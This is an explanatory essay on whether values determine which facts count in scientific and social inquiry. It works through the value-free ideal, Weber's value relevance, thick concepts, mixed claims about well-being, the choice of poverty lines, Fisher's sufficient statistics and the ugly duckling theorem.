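# Do values decide which facts count? Value judgements in scientific and social inquiry

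## The claim that facts alone can settle a question, and the terms of the dispute

Philosophers and social scientists have argued for more than a century about whether people can keep their values out of their inquiries. "Values" here means ideals, preferences, goals and anything else that makes a person care how the world turns out. One view is that research describes how things are, which doesn't depend on what anyone wants. The opposing view is that researchers' values influence what they choose to measure, and perhaps also whether they decide at the end that the evidence is good enough.

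In an invented example, two neighbours disagree over whether the council should lower the speed limit on their road. Both accept a traffic study which found that a lower limit would prevent about one serious injury every four years and add a minute to the journeys of 6,000 drivers a day. One neighbour thinks the injury settles the question in favour of the lower limit. The other calculates that drivers would lose 100 hours a day, or roughly 146,000 hours for every injury prevented, and thinks this settles it against. Neither has the facts wrong, and a better study would make both estimates more precise without resolving the disagreement.

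In *An Introduction to Values and Science*, the philosophers Elliott and Richards use the example of a nuclear power plant. Scientists can estimate how likely the plant is to malfunction, but people need values to decide whether to accept that risk. To make the estimate, the scientists must choose between safety records from every existing plant and records from similar plants only, and they may have to ask whether overestimating the danger is a worse mistake than underestimating it. So values may affect the estimate as well as the decision about whether to accept the risk.

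### Pure-fact rationalism and Hume's gap

Pure-fact rationalism is the view that facts, correctly gathered and reasoned about, settle a question without any value judgement, even about which facts matter. It is an extreme position that few people hold in full. A milder, related view is that science is objective to the degree that it gets the facts right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, few philosophers have fully endorsed even this view, but it recurs in the work of Rudolf Carnap, Karl Popper and other leading twentieth-century philosophers of science.

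Still, pure-fact rationalism is right that many arguments end when somebody looks up the answer. Many disputes that sound moral are about consequences, and if the neighbours had disagreed only over whether slower traffic hurts fewer people, the study would have settled it. The view also helps guard against wishful thinking, since people's politics can't change how many pedestrians were hit by cars last year.

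In June 2016 the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson came close to writing a modern manifesto for this view when he proposed a country called Rationalia with a one-line constitution: "All policy shall be based on the weight of evidence." Popular Science's *Neil deGrasse Tyson’s Proposed “Rationalia” Government Won’t Work* called this "a deceptive promise". Litt (2016) pointed out in *Rationalia, USA* that the proposal was not entirely serious, but Tyson (2016) went on to defend it in *Reflections on Rationalia*, where he acknowledged that critics commonly asked where such a country would get its morals. His own example shows why they asked. A citizen who wants to fund art in schools would propose a reason, such as that art makes people more creative, and the next question would be whether creativity is good for culture. Researchers can test whether art classes make people more creative, but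 someone has to say what a good culture is before anyone can collect evidence about what is good for it.

The underlying difficulty is an old one. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals slide from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be, and never explain how they got there. Try it with the speed limit:

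1. A lower limit would prevent one serious injury every four years, at a cost of 146,000 hours of drivers' time.
2. Therefore the council ought to lower the limit.

The second line doesn't follow without a further premise, such as "preventing a serious injury is worth 146,000 hours of other people's time", which nobody can establish by measuring the road. In *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, Hammersley (2017) gives the general rule that a conclusion about values always needs at least one value principle among its premises, even if the speaker leaves it unstated. The council would still need such a principle if it asked residents how much time they would give up for safety, as an economist might suggest. Their answer would be a fact, but acting on it would require the premise that the council ought to do what residents prefer.

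Hume's point concerns only conclusions about what to do. It gives no reason to think that the number of injuries depends on anyone's values, so a pure-fact rationalist could concede that facts alone don't settle policy questions and still say that they settle factual ones.

That retreat faces a problem at the start of inquiry. The university lecture notes *Main divisions of philosophy* describe what the philosopher Carl Hempel called the narrow inductivist conception of science, in which inquirers record all the facts, classify them, derive generalisations and then test further. Hempel objected that nobody can record all the facts. Real inquirers begin with a problem and a guess at the answer, then look for facts that bear on the guess. Once someone has asked whether slower traffic injures fewer people, injury counts are relevant whatever that person's politics, but the facts alone could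 not determine that this was the question to ask.

Otto Neurath had great confidence in science, but he rejected the idea that social science could supply political ends without values. He was a founding member of the Vienna Circle, the group that did most to make philosophy scientific in the 1920s and 1930s. He called the idea "pseudo-rationalism" (Brown, 2024, *Four Traditions in the History of Values in Science (1867-2000)*).

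### The value-free ideal

Most people who want to keep values out of science want something much weaker than pure-fact rationalism. They hold the value-free ideal, the norm that moral, social and political values should not affect the step from evidence to conclusion. Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* treats as standard the 2009 wording of Heather Douglas, a philosopher who opposes the ideal. In that wording, the judgements "internal to science", by which scientists evaluate and accept results, should be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". The ideal does not cover the choice of topic or the use of results in policy, so a scientist can study cancer in order to save lives without violating it.

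This depends on separating how someone came to a problem from what justifies the answer. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called these the context of discovery and the context of justification. Wanting to save lives explains why the scientist tested a drug, but it is not evidence that the drug works.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides research into four stages: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting an answer, and applying the result. Almost everyone agrees that values influence the first and last stages, so the dispute is about the middle two. Gathering evidence is harder to place, because the encyclopedia's statement of the value-free ideal covers it, while Douglas's focuses on what happens once the results are in. Elliott finds a range of versions of the ideal. At the strict end, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi may have wanted even the choice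 of topics in pure research to rest on scientific promise alone. At the loose end, some recent defenders protect only the inference itself and let values shape the concepts that scientists use. Because the versions differ, critics often refute one without refuting another.

"Value-free" is also a misleading name, because scientists cannot choose between theories without valuing something. When a researcher fits a curve to scattered data points, a complicated curve will pass closer to the points, but a simple one will be easier to use and explain. The data don't determine how much accuracy to trade for simplicity. Philosophers call features such as accuracy epistemic values, meaning that people value them because they contribute to knowledge. In 1977 Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, listed five: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for further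 research. Non-epistemic values are moral, social, political and personal. The value-free ideal allows epistemic values in inference but excludes non-epistemic ones.

Helen Longino and Phyllis Rooney, two feminist philosophers of science, argued in the 1990s that nobody can draw a sharp border between epistemic and other values. If accepted theories contain a prejudice, for instance, valuing consistency with them protects the prejudice. Longino offered a rival to the traditional list of values, and hers included novelty and applicability to human needs. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a cleaner test: a value is epistemic if it promotes acquiring true beliefs. Elliott objects that scientists may be unable to apply the test to a given case until they know which beliefs are true, and by then they no longer need it. That seems right as far as it goes, but predictive accuracy is still clearly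 on one side of the border and a sponsor's profits on the other.

### Weber, the consensus and its decline

The modern argument took shape in Germany. In 1904 Max Weber, Werner Sombart and Edgar Jaffé became editors of the *Archiv für Sozialwissenschaft und Sozialpolitik*, which Public Seminar's *A Continuing Conversation from the Archiv to Social Research* (2014) describes as the most eminent social science journal in the German-speaking world for almost three decades. The journal published research and criticised legislation, and the new editors had to explain how it could do both and stay scientific.

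In *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*, Weber explained why facts alone cannot settle what people should do. Scientists can work out whether a means will achieve an end, and whether achieving it will require sacrificing other things people care about. They can also show that someone's ideals contradict each other. But "An empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do", and Weber added that a compromise between the parties is no truer scientifically than the extremes. Yet he also held that people's highest values determine where social scientists direct their attention, an idea he called value relevance. He thought a proof should still hold for a reader in China who rejected the author's ethics entirely. He conceded that faulty data might keep scholars from fully reaching that standard, but told them to strive for it anyway.

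Weber and his opponents belonged to the same professional association, the Verein für Socialpolitik, which economists had founded in the early 1870s to promote social reform. Its long-serving chairman, Gustav Schmoller, thought economics was an ethical science and would be sterile without value judgements. Goldschmidt, Kolev and Störring, in *Max Weber, Contextual Economics, and Schmollers Jahrbuch*, quote Schmoller praising the "historical and ethical conception" of society that the discipline had reached. Weber and Schmoller clashed publicly after a meeting in Mannheim in 1905, ostensibly about cartels. The dispute over value judgements, the *Werturteilsstreit*, peaked in Vienna in 1909 and again at a committee session in January 1914, before the First World War cooled it.

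Two remarks in Weber's later essay, *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, complicate the usual picture of him as wanting to keep values out of social inquiry. In the first, Weber warns that a lecturer can push a preference with special force by "letting the facts speak for themselves". The second implies that unusual values can help a person see facts. Schmoller would have kept Marxists and doctrinaire free-traders out of university posts, and a leading jurist wanted no anarchists teaching law. Weber thought an anarchist could be an excellent legal scholar, because someone who stands outside the usual convictions may notice problems that everyone else takes for granted. Hammersley argues that later critics mostly attacked a cruder position than Weber's, since Weber never asked researchers to be neutral about truth or promised that their findings would help all parties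 equally.

For several decades after the middle of the twentieth century, English-speaking philosophers of science were close to a consensus that science should be value-free. Dissenters included C. West Churchman in 1948 and Richard Rudner in 1953, but Brown reports that the topic of science and political ideology disappeared from the journal *Philosophy of Science* in the early 1960s. The ideal also spread well beyond philosophy. In *Rethinking the Conceptual Space for Science in Society after the VFI*, Branch and Douglas (2023) trace both the model of the independent science adviser and science education's focus on scientific literacy to this ideal.

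Brown dates the change by two works. Longino's *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) argued that scientists need background assumptions to connect evidence to theory, and that those assumptions carry values. Douglas's "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) argued that scientists must weigh the harm their errors could do, a conclusion Douglas had reached by studying how regulators handled dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Elliott writes that the dominant position among philosophers of science is now that the value-free ideal should be abandoned. But Elliott and Richards list half a dozen attempts since 2023 to revive the ideal in some form, and point out that several defenders argue from the social importance of having a source of information everyone can trust. That is a non-epistemic reason for keeping non-epistemic values out of science, but it is coherent, since a person can have moral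 reasons for wanting science to be impartial.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that science isn't value-free may mean that **values select facts**, by guiding which questions people ask, which concepts they use and which data they collect. They may mean that **values affect inference**, so that people with the same evidence reach different conclusions because they care about different things. Or they may mean that **values defeat objectivity**, so that results hold only for those who share the researcher's values. People can very easily argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

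Values can select facts without affecting inference. Imagine that a children's charity paid for the traffic study and had it count only injuries to children. The charity's values chose the data, but a motoring lobbyist who detests the charity would get the same count from the same hospital records. The example refutes pure-fact rationalism, which denied that anyone needs a value judgement even about which facts matter, but it is compatible with the value-free ideal. A study of only injured children may well give the council a lopsided picture, but the mistake is to infer from "the limit prevents injuries to children" that "the limit does more good than harm", which the data never supported. Elliott cites a good deal of recent work in which values that entered at the choice of question also influenced the results. That is a reason to expect this to happen often, but showing that it happened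 in a particular case takes evidence about that case.

Values can affect an inference without stopping it from being objective. Suppose two engineers agree that a plant's chance of a serious fault is about one in 10,000 a year. One declares the plant safe, and the other refuses to because he dreads an accident more than a delay. Their values have affected their conclusions, but both can state the standard of safety they used, and an outsider can check whether the data meet it. If new tests put the risk at one in ten million, both may well declare the plant safe. Their conclusions would fail to be objective only if their values settled the answer whatever the tests found, or if the influence of those values left the standard too well hidden for anyone to criticise.

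The inference works only if objectivity is defined as the absence of values. Any value in the reasoning then rules out objectivity, but saying so just restates the claim about inference and is no longer a damaging criticism. Hammersley counts at least five common meanings of "objective", and on several of them, such as relying on evidence that other people can inspect, the cautious engineer is as objective as the confident one. Likewise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks value-free science is impossible can either give up on objectivity or work out a better account of it.

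The claim that values affect scientists' conclusions can mean that this happens, that it is unavoidable, or that it is legitimate. Showing only that it happens does not refute the value-free ideal, just as finding that some judges take bribes does not refute the ideal of an honest court. To refute the ideal, a critic must show either that scientists cannot even get closer to it by trying, or that it would be wrong for them to do so.

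## The argument that values select and classify the facts

Hempel's point that nobody can record all the facts is the start of a longer argument against pure-fact rationalism. Imagine a collision on the neighbours' road. A police officer who wrote down every fact about it would have to include the car's speed and the state of its tyres, but also the colour of the driver's socks, the distance from the bumper to each leaf on the verge, and how all those distances changed in each hundredth of a second. The officer would never finish. The argument runs like this:

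1. The facts about any event are endless.
2. An inquiry can take in only some of them, so it must leave most of them out.
3. Nothing in the facts themselves determines which ones to keep.
4. So something else does, and that is what the inquirer cares about.

The first two steps are hard to deny. A critic might reject the third by arguing that the worn tyres caused the crash and the socks didn't, and that causes are facts. But the crash had endless causes too, including the invention of the car and the driver's decision to take a job across town. The officer picks out the tyres because the police want to know whom to blame and how to prevent another crash. An engineer at the car company might ask only why the airbag didn't inflate.

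### Value relevance and significant truths

The German philosopher Heinrich Rickert gave the argument its classic form in *The Limits of Concept Formation in Natural Science* (1896–1902). Rickert thought no description of reality could be complete, because there is always another thing to describe and always more detail in any one thing. Natural scientists deal with this by looking for what many things have in common and ignoring the rest. Historians can't, because they want to understand one particular event, and generalising would leave out what makes it distinctive. Rickert argued that they instead select the features that bear on values their culture recognises, such as law, art, religion and the state. They can do this without approving or disapproving of what they study. For example, a historian can see that the French Revolution mattered without deciding whether it did France good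 or harm.

Weber adopted this idea, value relevance, and used it against people who hoped that general laws would select the facts worth explaining in social science. Suppose psychologists one day analysed all of social life into its ultimate elements and found exact laws for them. Weber thought these laws would be useful in the way that an organic chemistry textbook is useful to someone studying the history of plants and animals, but they would not determine what is worth explaining. A historian of capitalism, for example, is interested in the fact that exchange now happens on a mass scale and holds a whole society together. No law of exchange makes that fact important, because buying and selling had the same general features in the ancient world as in modern Europe.

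Rickert hoped that the values that guide the selection of facts were valid for everyone. Weber thought they changed from one age to the next, so social scientists would always have new questions. But he distinguished value relevance from value judgements, which he defined in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality* as practical evaluations of things as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. For example, a banker and a Marxist can agree that capitalism is worth studying but disagree about whether it is good.

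The philosopher Philip Kitcher extended the argument to natural science in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He argued that scientists want significant truths, rather than just any truths, such as the number of leaves on a verge, and that nature doesn't determine which truths are significant. He compared science to map-making. The map of the London Underground leaves out the streets and distorts the distances because passengers need to know where to change trains, but whether it shows the stations in the right order doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Kitcher also drew diagrams, which he called significance graphs, to show how a dull technical question gets its interest from bigger questions and from practical projects. In these diagrams, curiosity and usefulness are usually hard to separate.

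### Whether curiosity could do the selecting

The argument's conclusion is only that something the inquirer cares about selects the facts. It doesn't follow that moral or political values select them, since people also care about finding things out. An astronomer who studies black holes because they are fascinating has chosen a topic without taking any view about justice. John Dupré grants this in *Fact and Value*, although he sharply criticises the idea that science deals only in facts. He thinks that whether electrons have a negative charge affects only our cognitive interests. He adds that this is because most of physics doesn't otherwise matter to us, and that we can infer nothing from it about the sciences that do.

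Prediction can't select facts by itself, even if it seems a more impersonal standard, because nearly every fact helps to predict something. The colour of the driver's socks, for example, helps to predict the colour of the driver's laundry. Someone has to decide which predictions are worth having, and social scientists usually choose to predict things like unemployment, crime and illness, which people care about for moral reasons. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Beyond the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (1982), called it a prejudice to think that reason exists only to make predictions. He noted that people who argue for that view must have some intellectual interest besides prediction, since their argument predicts nothing.

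Explanatory power is a better criterion. A theory that explains tides, orbits and falling apples is more impressive than one that explains only apples, and a physicist can prefer it without making an ethical judgement. Kitcher doubted that explanatory power could rank all truths, because an explanation answers a question, and people with different purposes ask different questions about the same thing. It also helps little with Weber's problem, where the aim is to understand one society rather than to find a law. So cognitive interests are probably enough to select the facts in much of mathematics and physics, but they are rarely enough in research on poverty or crime. Pure-fact rationalism fails in either case, because even a cognitive interest, such as an astronomer's wish to understand black holes, doesn't come from the data.

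The standard reply, from the American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel's *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (part of a 1961 book), accepts nearly all of this but denies that it matters. Suppose an economist studies what keeps markets free because she believes that free markets embody an important human value, and a physiologist studies what keeps the human body at a constant temperature. Both chose their topics because of their interests, but those interests don't bear on whether they weighed the evidence properly. Nagel added that we might not care about the tides or the planets if we weren't human, so if selection by interest made sociology subjective, it would make astronomy subjective too.

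Nagel is right about this. The argument shows that values, in a broad sense, select facts, but it does not support the claims about inference and objectivity. Someone has to choose which quantity to study, but mathematicians can then prove that some summaries of the data lose no information about it.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

After selecting facts, an inquirer has to describe them, and this gives critics of value-free science a stronger argument. Many ordinary words describe something and judge it at the same time. Philosophers call the ideas these words express thick concepts. Putnam's best-known example, from *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), is "cruel". A historian can write that a king was cruel and that his cruelty provoked a rebellion. This claim explains the rebellion and could be false, but it also condemns the king.

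Putnam argued against splitting "cruel" into a description, "causes great suffering", and a judgement, "and that is bad", because the description doesn't pick out the right acts. Surgeons who operated before anaesthetics caused terrible suffering and usually weren't cruel, while someone can be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. To tell which acts are cruel, a historian has to understand what people are objecting to when they use the word.

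In the 1982 paper Putnam had made a broader claim, that "coherent" and "simple" are value terms as well. To call a theory coherent and simple is, in the right setting, to say that people ought to accept it. People also disagree about what counts as simple, with no agreed method for settling the matter, much as they disagree about justice. So anyone who concludes from such disagreements that ethics is mere feeling would have to say the same about the standards of physics. This is a good argument against people who want values out of science because they think all values are subjective. It does much less damage to the value-free ideal, which already makes room for epistemic values. (Putnam would have resisted separating these from moral values, since he thought that both kinds get their authority from our idea of human flourishing.)

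Dupré's examples are closer to working science. One is the sentence "Sam is a violent little boy", which is a criticism of Sam, and probably of his parents, when said to them at a nursery. A psychologist could try to make it purely factual by defining a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour. Dupré answers that the precise definition has a point only because people already wanted to evaluate children's behaviour. A score of 84 on an aggression scale is useless until people know whether 84 is bad.

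Dupré makes a similar point about inflation. Suppose that food prices rise by 10 per cent, air fares fall by 10 per cent, and the country spends the same amount on each. A price index weighted by total spending will show no inflation, yet a pensioner who never flies pays 10 per cent more for food. Economists can calculate both figures accurately. Which one they should use to adjust pensions depends on whether the government wants to protect pensioners' standard of living or, as Dupré drily suggests, to save the taxpayer money.

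Nagel replied to an argument of this sort from the political philosopher Leo Strauss, who had written that a strictly factual report on a concentration camp, one that avoided the word "cruelty", would read as bitter satire. Nagel answered that "value judgement" has two senses. To make a *characterising* judgement is to estimate how far a case fits a recognised type. A vet does this when concluding from a dog's blood that the dog is anaemic, which may take skill because nobody has defined the normal number of red blood cells exactly. To make an *appraising* judgement is to approve or disapprove, as when the vet adds that anaemia is bad for the dog. The vet can't deplore the dog's anaemia without first diagnosing it, but can diagnose it without deploring anything. Nagel conceded that social scientists often make both kinds of judgement at once and that separating them may be awkward, but he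 thought this was a practical difficulty, which physicists share when they call a pump inefficient.

The distinction works well for anaemia, and it works for "cruel" in the many cases where everyone agrees which acts are cruel. But in a characterising judgement, as Nagel defined it, a researcher measures a case against a type that is "commonly recognized" and more or less clearly defined. When people disagree about the type, researchers cannot do this until somebody settles what the type should be.

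### Mixed claims

Well-being is such a case. Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, introduced the term "mixed claim" for what researchers say about it. A claim is mixed if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation.
2. At least one of its variables has a definition that presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement.

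Researchers who want to test whether people with several friends have greater well-being than people with none must first decide what well-being means, and that decision requires a view about what makes a life go well. If well-being means pleasant feelings, they can ask people about their moods. If it means getting what one wants from life, a hermit who wanted solitude and got it scores very well. If it means developing one's human capacities, the same hermit may do badly while feeling fine. Researchers on divorce face a similar choice when they decide what counts as a harm.

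In *Value-Added Science*, Alexandrova distinguishes this argument from two more familiar ones. In one, values settle which theory to accept when the facts aren't enough, and in the other, they settle how much evidence to demand. A mixed claim involves values even when the evidence is plentiful and nobody doubts it. Some psychologists hope to avoid value judgements by measuring only people's own evaluations of their lives, but in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* she replies that they still have to decide which of those evaluations matter. She concludes that scientists should keep mixed claims and develop principles for using them properly, because dropping them would mean dropping well-being, health and freedom as topics.

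A mixed claim needn't contain any evaluative language. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, gives the example of Covid deaths in England. The public health agency at first counted any death after a positive test, and later only deaths within 28 days of one. Both counts are arithmetic, but the agency's director of health improvement explained that officials had chosen the original method to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic, which means they thought an undercount would be the worse mistake. Similarly, anyone with scales and a tape measure can apply the definition of obesity as a body mass index above 30, but health officials drew that line to identify people at high risk of illness.

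### Counting the poor

The definition of poverty can greatly change how many people count as poor. An *absolute* line is a fixed amount of purchasing power, meant to cover basic needs. A *relative* line rises and falls with incomes in the country, and is often set at 60 per cent of the median. In a village of five people who live on $4, $8, $20, $30 and $60 a day, one person is poor under an absolute line of $5. The median is $20, so the relative line is $12, and two people are poor.

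If everyone's income doubles, nobody is below $5 any more, so absolute poverty vanishes. The relative line doubles to $24, and the same two people are still below it. Suppose instead that, from the original incomes, the person in the middle drops from $20 to $13 while everyone else stays the same. The relative line falls to $7.80, the villager on $8 stops being poor, and relative poverty halves even though one person lost money and nobody gained any. An absolute line can also give odd results, because it can class people as not poor when they can't afford what their neighbours regard as necessities. Which measure is better depends on whether poverty is bad because people go without food and shelter or because they can't take part in the life around them.

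The best-known absolute poverty line is the World Bank's, which rose from $2.15 to $3.00 a day in 2025. To set it, the Bank's statisticians convert the poverty lines that low-income countries use into international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices, and take the median. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the median of 23 countries was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00. The Bank's estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million.

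None of those 125 million people had become poorer. The Bank had changed several things at once, including its price data and household surveys, especially India's. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separates the effects using figures for 2024. The estimate for that year was about 692 million before the revision. The new data showed that the world's poorest people could buy more than statisticians had thought. If the Bank had raised the line only for inflation, to $2.38, the count would therefore have fallen to about 540 million. With the line at $3.00, the same data give 817 million. About 277 million people count as poor under the $3.00 line but not under the $2.38 line, although their incomes are the same in both counts.

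Part of that difference is a correction for better measurement rather than a result of somebody's values. The line rose mainly because several low-income countries had raised their own lines, and Our World in Data reports that they did so mostly after improving their surveys. A better survey records more of what a household consumes, so a family looks richer on paper even if it lives exactly as before. Statisticians then have to raise the line to mark the same standard of living.

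Setting a poverty line requires value judgements. Each country has to decide what a person can't decently go without, and the World Bank decided to follow the standards of the poorest countries. National poverty lines run from $1.48 a day in the Democratic Republic of Congo to $43.16 in Norway. If the Bank used a line of about $30, close to the British one, it would count 80 per cent of humanity as poor.

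The choice of poverty line can even change the direction of a trend. Between 1990 and 2022, on the World Bank's revised figures, the number of people living below $3.00 a day fell by about 1.5 billion. The number below $8.30, the line typical of upper-middle-income countries, rose slightly, from 3.7 billion to 3.8 billion. The world has clearly made progress against poverty at the lower line, but at the higher line the answer depends on whether one counts people or percentages. The world's population grew from about 5.3 billion to 8 billion over the period, so the share below $8.30 fell from roughly 70 per cent to less than half.

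### Whether a difference of definition is a disagreement

Defenders of value-free science can point out that these figures don't contradict each other. A socialist and a libertarian can both accept that 540 million people live on less than $2.38 a day and that 817 million live on less than $3.00. Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, build on this point with a test that looks for bifurcation points, steps in the reasoning where two sets of values lead from the same evidence to incompatible conclusions. Conclusions that merely differ don't count, because people who care about different things will report different aspects of the evidence. The test also excludes values that nobody holds, since otherwise any inference would contain infinitely many bifurcation points.

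Poverty is one of their examples. If one researcher measures absolute poverty and another measures relative poverty, there is a bifurcation point only if both think they are describing a single thing called poverty. In that case, "more than 600 million people were extremely poor in 2024" is true for someone who uses the $3.00 line and false for someone who uses $2.38.

Their remedy is for economists to report which definition produced which result, since the United Kingdom had more poverty than France in the 1980s by some definitions and less by others. The World Bank already goes some way towards this by letting users of its data website set their own poverty line. Nagel had suggested a similar remedy for statements about means and ends. A man who needs a car can borrow the money from a bank or from his friends. He may hate owing his friends, but "he could get the car by borrowing from them"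 is true however he feels about it.

Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, answers two versions of the reply. Some people suggest that scientists should avoid value-laden terms altogether, but he objects that this would make it much harder to study what matters to us. Others suggest making every claim conditional on a definition, and Elliott answers that somebody still has to choose the definition. An economist can state precisely what gross domestic product includes, but makes a value judgement in reporting that figure instead of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which also takes account of health and education.

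That is true, but a defender of the value-free ideal can reply that choosing what to report is selection, which the ideal has always allowed. Elliott's point has more force when results are used outside research. Governments have promised to end extreme poverty by 2030, and they need a single poverty line to measure their progress. The World Bank aims to reduce the figure to 3 per cent and now projects 9 per cent. A minister who asks whether the country is on course will not be content with a list of conditional answers, so whoever picks the headline figure makes a value judgement on the minister's behalf. Menon and Stegenga can accept this, because they claim that scientists should act as if science should be value-free, even if it can never be.

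Lewens goes further and argues that choosing a definition does not always come before the real science, because scientists sometimes research which definition is best. He is responding to the best reply he can construct for the other side, that values help scientists define their terms but are no longer needed once testing begins.

Lewens takes his example from conservation biology. In 2012 the geneticist Richard Frankham and colleagues asked how conservationists should define a species. One definition counts a group of animals with a common ancestry as a species if biologists can reliably tell it apart from other groups. Another counts animals as the same species if they can breed with each other. When farms and roads break up a habitat, small isolated populations diverge by chance and soon become distinguishable, so the first definition classifies them as separate species. Conservationists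 then hesitate to bring in mates from elsewhere, and the animals become inbred. But if a definition groups together populations that have adapted to very different conditions, conservationists may cross them and get offspring suited to neither. Frankham and colleagues recommended the breeding definition because it balances these two dangers and so does most for biodiversity. Lewens thinks the value of biodiversity is part of their evidence, and that this isn't wishful thinking because they had to show how each definition would affect real populations.

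A defender of value-free science can also appeal to Nagel's conditional form. "If you want to preserve biodiversity, define species by interbreeding" is a claim about means and ends, and a property developer who cares nothing for wildlife could check it and agree. Lewens can answer that the biologists went further by advising their colleagues, in a scientific journal, to adopt the definition. Someone could insist that the advice isn't science, but Lewens points out that calling science value-free is trivial if "science" just means whatever contains no value judgements.

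## What mathematics says about reducing data

A poverty count reduces the budgets of millions of households to one number, and nearly every statistical method reduces data in a similar way. This suggests a version of the selection argument about methods instead of topics, in which every method discards some data, people discard what they don't care about, and so every method reflects somebody's values.

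The British statistician R. A. Fisher (1922) wrote in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* that "the object of statistical methods is the reduction of data". Nobody can take in thousands of separate figures, so the statistician replaces them with a few that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. Fisher counted information as relevant if it helped to estimate the quantities under discussion, and he thought that much of the information in any sample was irrelevant by that standard. This standard suited the changing aims of statistics. According to Hand (2015), in *From evidence to understanding*, statisticians originally summarised populations, economies and social conditions, and they began to aim at inferring underlying mechanisms as well only in the twentieth century.

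Fisher made relevance depend on what the statistician wants to know. But he also showed that, once the statistician has specified that, a summary can sometimes keep all the relevant information in the data.

### Summaries that lose nothing

A statistic is any number calculated from a sample. Fisher called a statistic sufficient for a quantity if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about that quantity.

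Suppose a statistician tosses a coin ten times to estimate its bias, *p*, the fixed probability that it lands heads, and gets five heads. Each particular sequence with five heads has probability *p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁵. There are 252 such sequences, so once we know that there were five heads, each has a probability of 1 in 252, whatever the value of *p*. The order of the tosses therefore gives no further information about *p*, and the statistician can discard it. The number of heads is called a sufficient statistic for *p*.

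Now suppose someone asks whether the coin's bias drifts. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair throughout, and another is that it has a 90% chance of landing heads on each of the first five tosses and a 90% chance of landing tails on each of the last five. If the record shows five heads followed by five tails, it is about 357 times more probable on the drifting hypothesis than on the fair one. If heads and tails alternate, the record is about 18 times less probable on the drifting hypothesis. Both records contain five heads, so anyone who kept only that number has lost this evidence about drift.

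"Sufficient" is therefore always short for "sufficient for this quantity, given this model". Fisher left the choice of model to the practical statistician, but he didn't think it was arbitrary, because the statistician can test how well the model fits the data. (The test may need the very details that the summary discards. Nobody can check whether a coin drifts by looking at the total number of heads.)

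Fisher also noticed that statisticians who want different things will disagree about relevance. In analysing tables of smallpox patients, one school of statisticians used the proportion who had been vaccinated, while others dismissed it as irrelevant. If 90 per cent of vaccinated patients recover and 50 per cent of the others do, the correlation between vaccination and recovery is 0.44 in a hospital with 100 patients of each kind, but only 0.34 in a hospital with 1,000 vaccinated patients and 100 unvaccinated ones. The proportion vaccinated is therefore irrelevant to a patient who wants to know how much the vaccine improves the odds, but it matters to someone who wants to know how much of the variation in one hospital's results is associated with vaccination.

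### The ugly duckling theorem

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that grouping together the things that are most alike, with no particular question in mind, can't reduce data unless some properties count for more than others. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after the Hans Christian Andersen story.

Take two ordinary ducklings, A and B, and the cygnet, C. Treat a property as the class of things that have it, so that if A and B are yellow and C is grey, "yellow" is the class containing A and B. Three things can form exactly eight classes:

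- the empty class
- A alone, B alone, and C alone
- A with B, A with C, and B with C
- all three together

A and B belong together in exactly two of these classes, the one containing just those two and the one containing all three. The same is true of A and C, and of B and C. So if we measure similarity by counting shared properties, the cygnet is as similar to each duckling as the ducklings are to each other.

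However many birds there are, every pair shares the same number of classes. With *n* things, that number is 2ⁿ⁻², because a class containing both members of a pair can include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* turns this count into a score. With three things, A and B share two classes, A belongs to two that exclude B, and B belongs to two that exclude A, so they share two classes out of six, or one third. Any two different things in a finite world get the same score.

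Blumson argues that it is surprisingly hard to solve the problem by denying that most of these classes are real properties, even though being yellow is a property and "being either duckling A or the cygnet" seems contrived. The philosopher David Armstrong, for instance, accepted properties formed with "and" (as long as something has them) but rejected properties formed with "or". If a tile is red and square, he must therefore accept being red-and-square as a property. But being red is the same as being "either red, or red and square", so redness is itself an "or" property, and Armstrong must reject it unless redness and being red-and-square are one property. The same goes for squareness. Redness and squareness are then identical, the tile has only one property, and any two different things resemble each other to degree zero.

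Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties but give them different weights. If "yellow" counts three times as much as any other class, the two ducklings score four shared points and every other pair scores two, which restores the common-sense answer. The theorem proves that similarity needs weights, but it doesn't establish where they come from.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that which properties matter when we compare things depends on our interests. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), he described luggage at an airport. A bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Each would sort the bags differently, and none would be mistaken about them. David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others regardless of anyone's interests,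 and he looked to physics for the most natural ones, such as mass and charge. Blumson points out that ordinary objects don't usually resemble each other in those respects, so a list of fundamental physical properties won't help much in judging how similar two ducks are.

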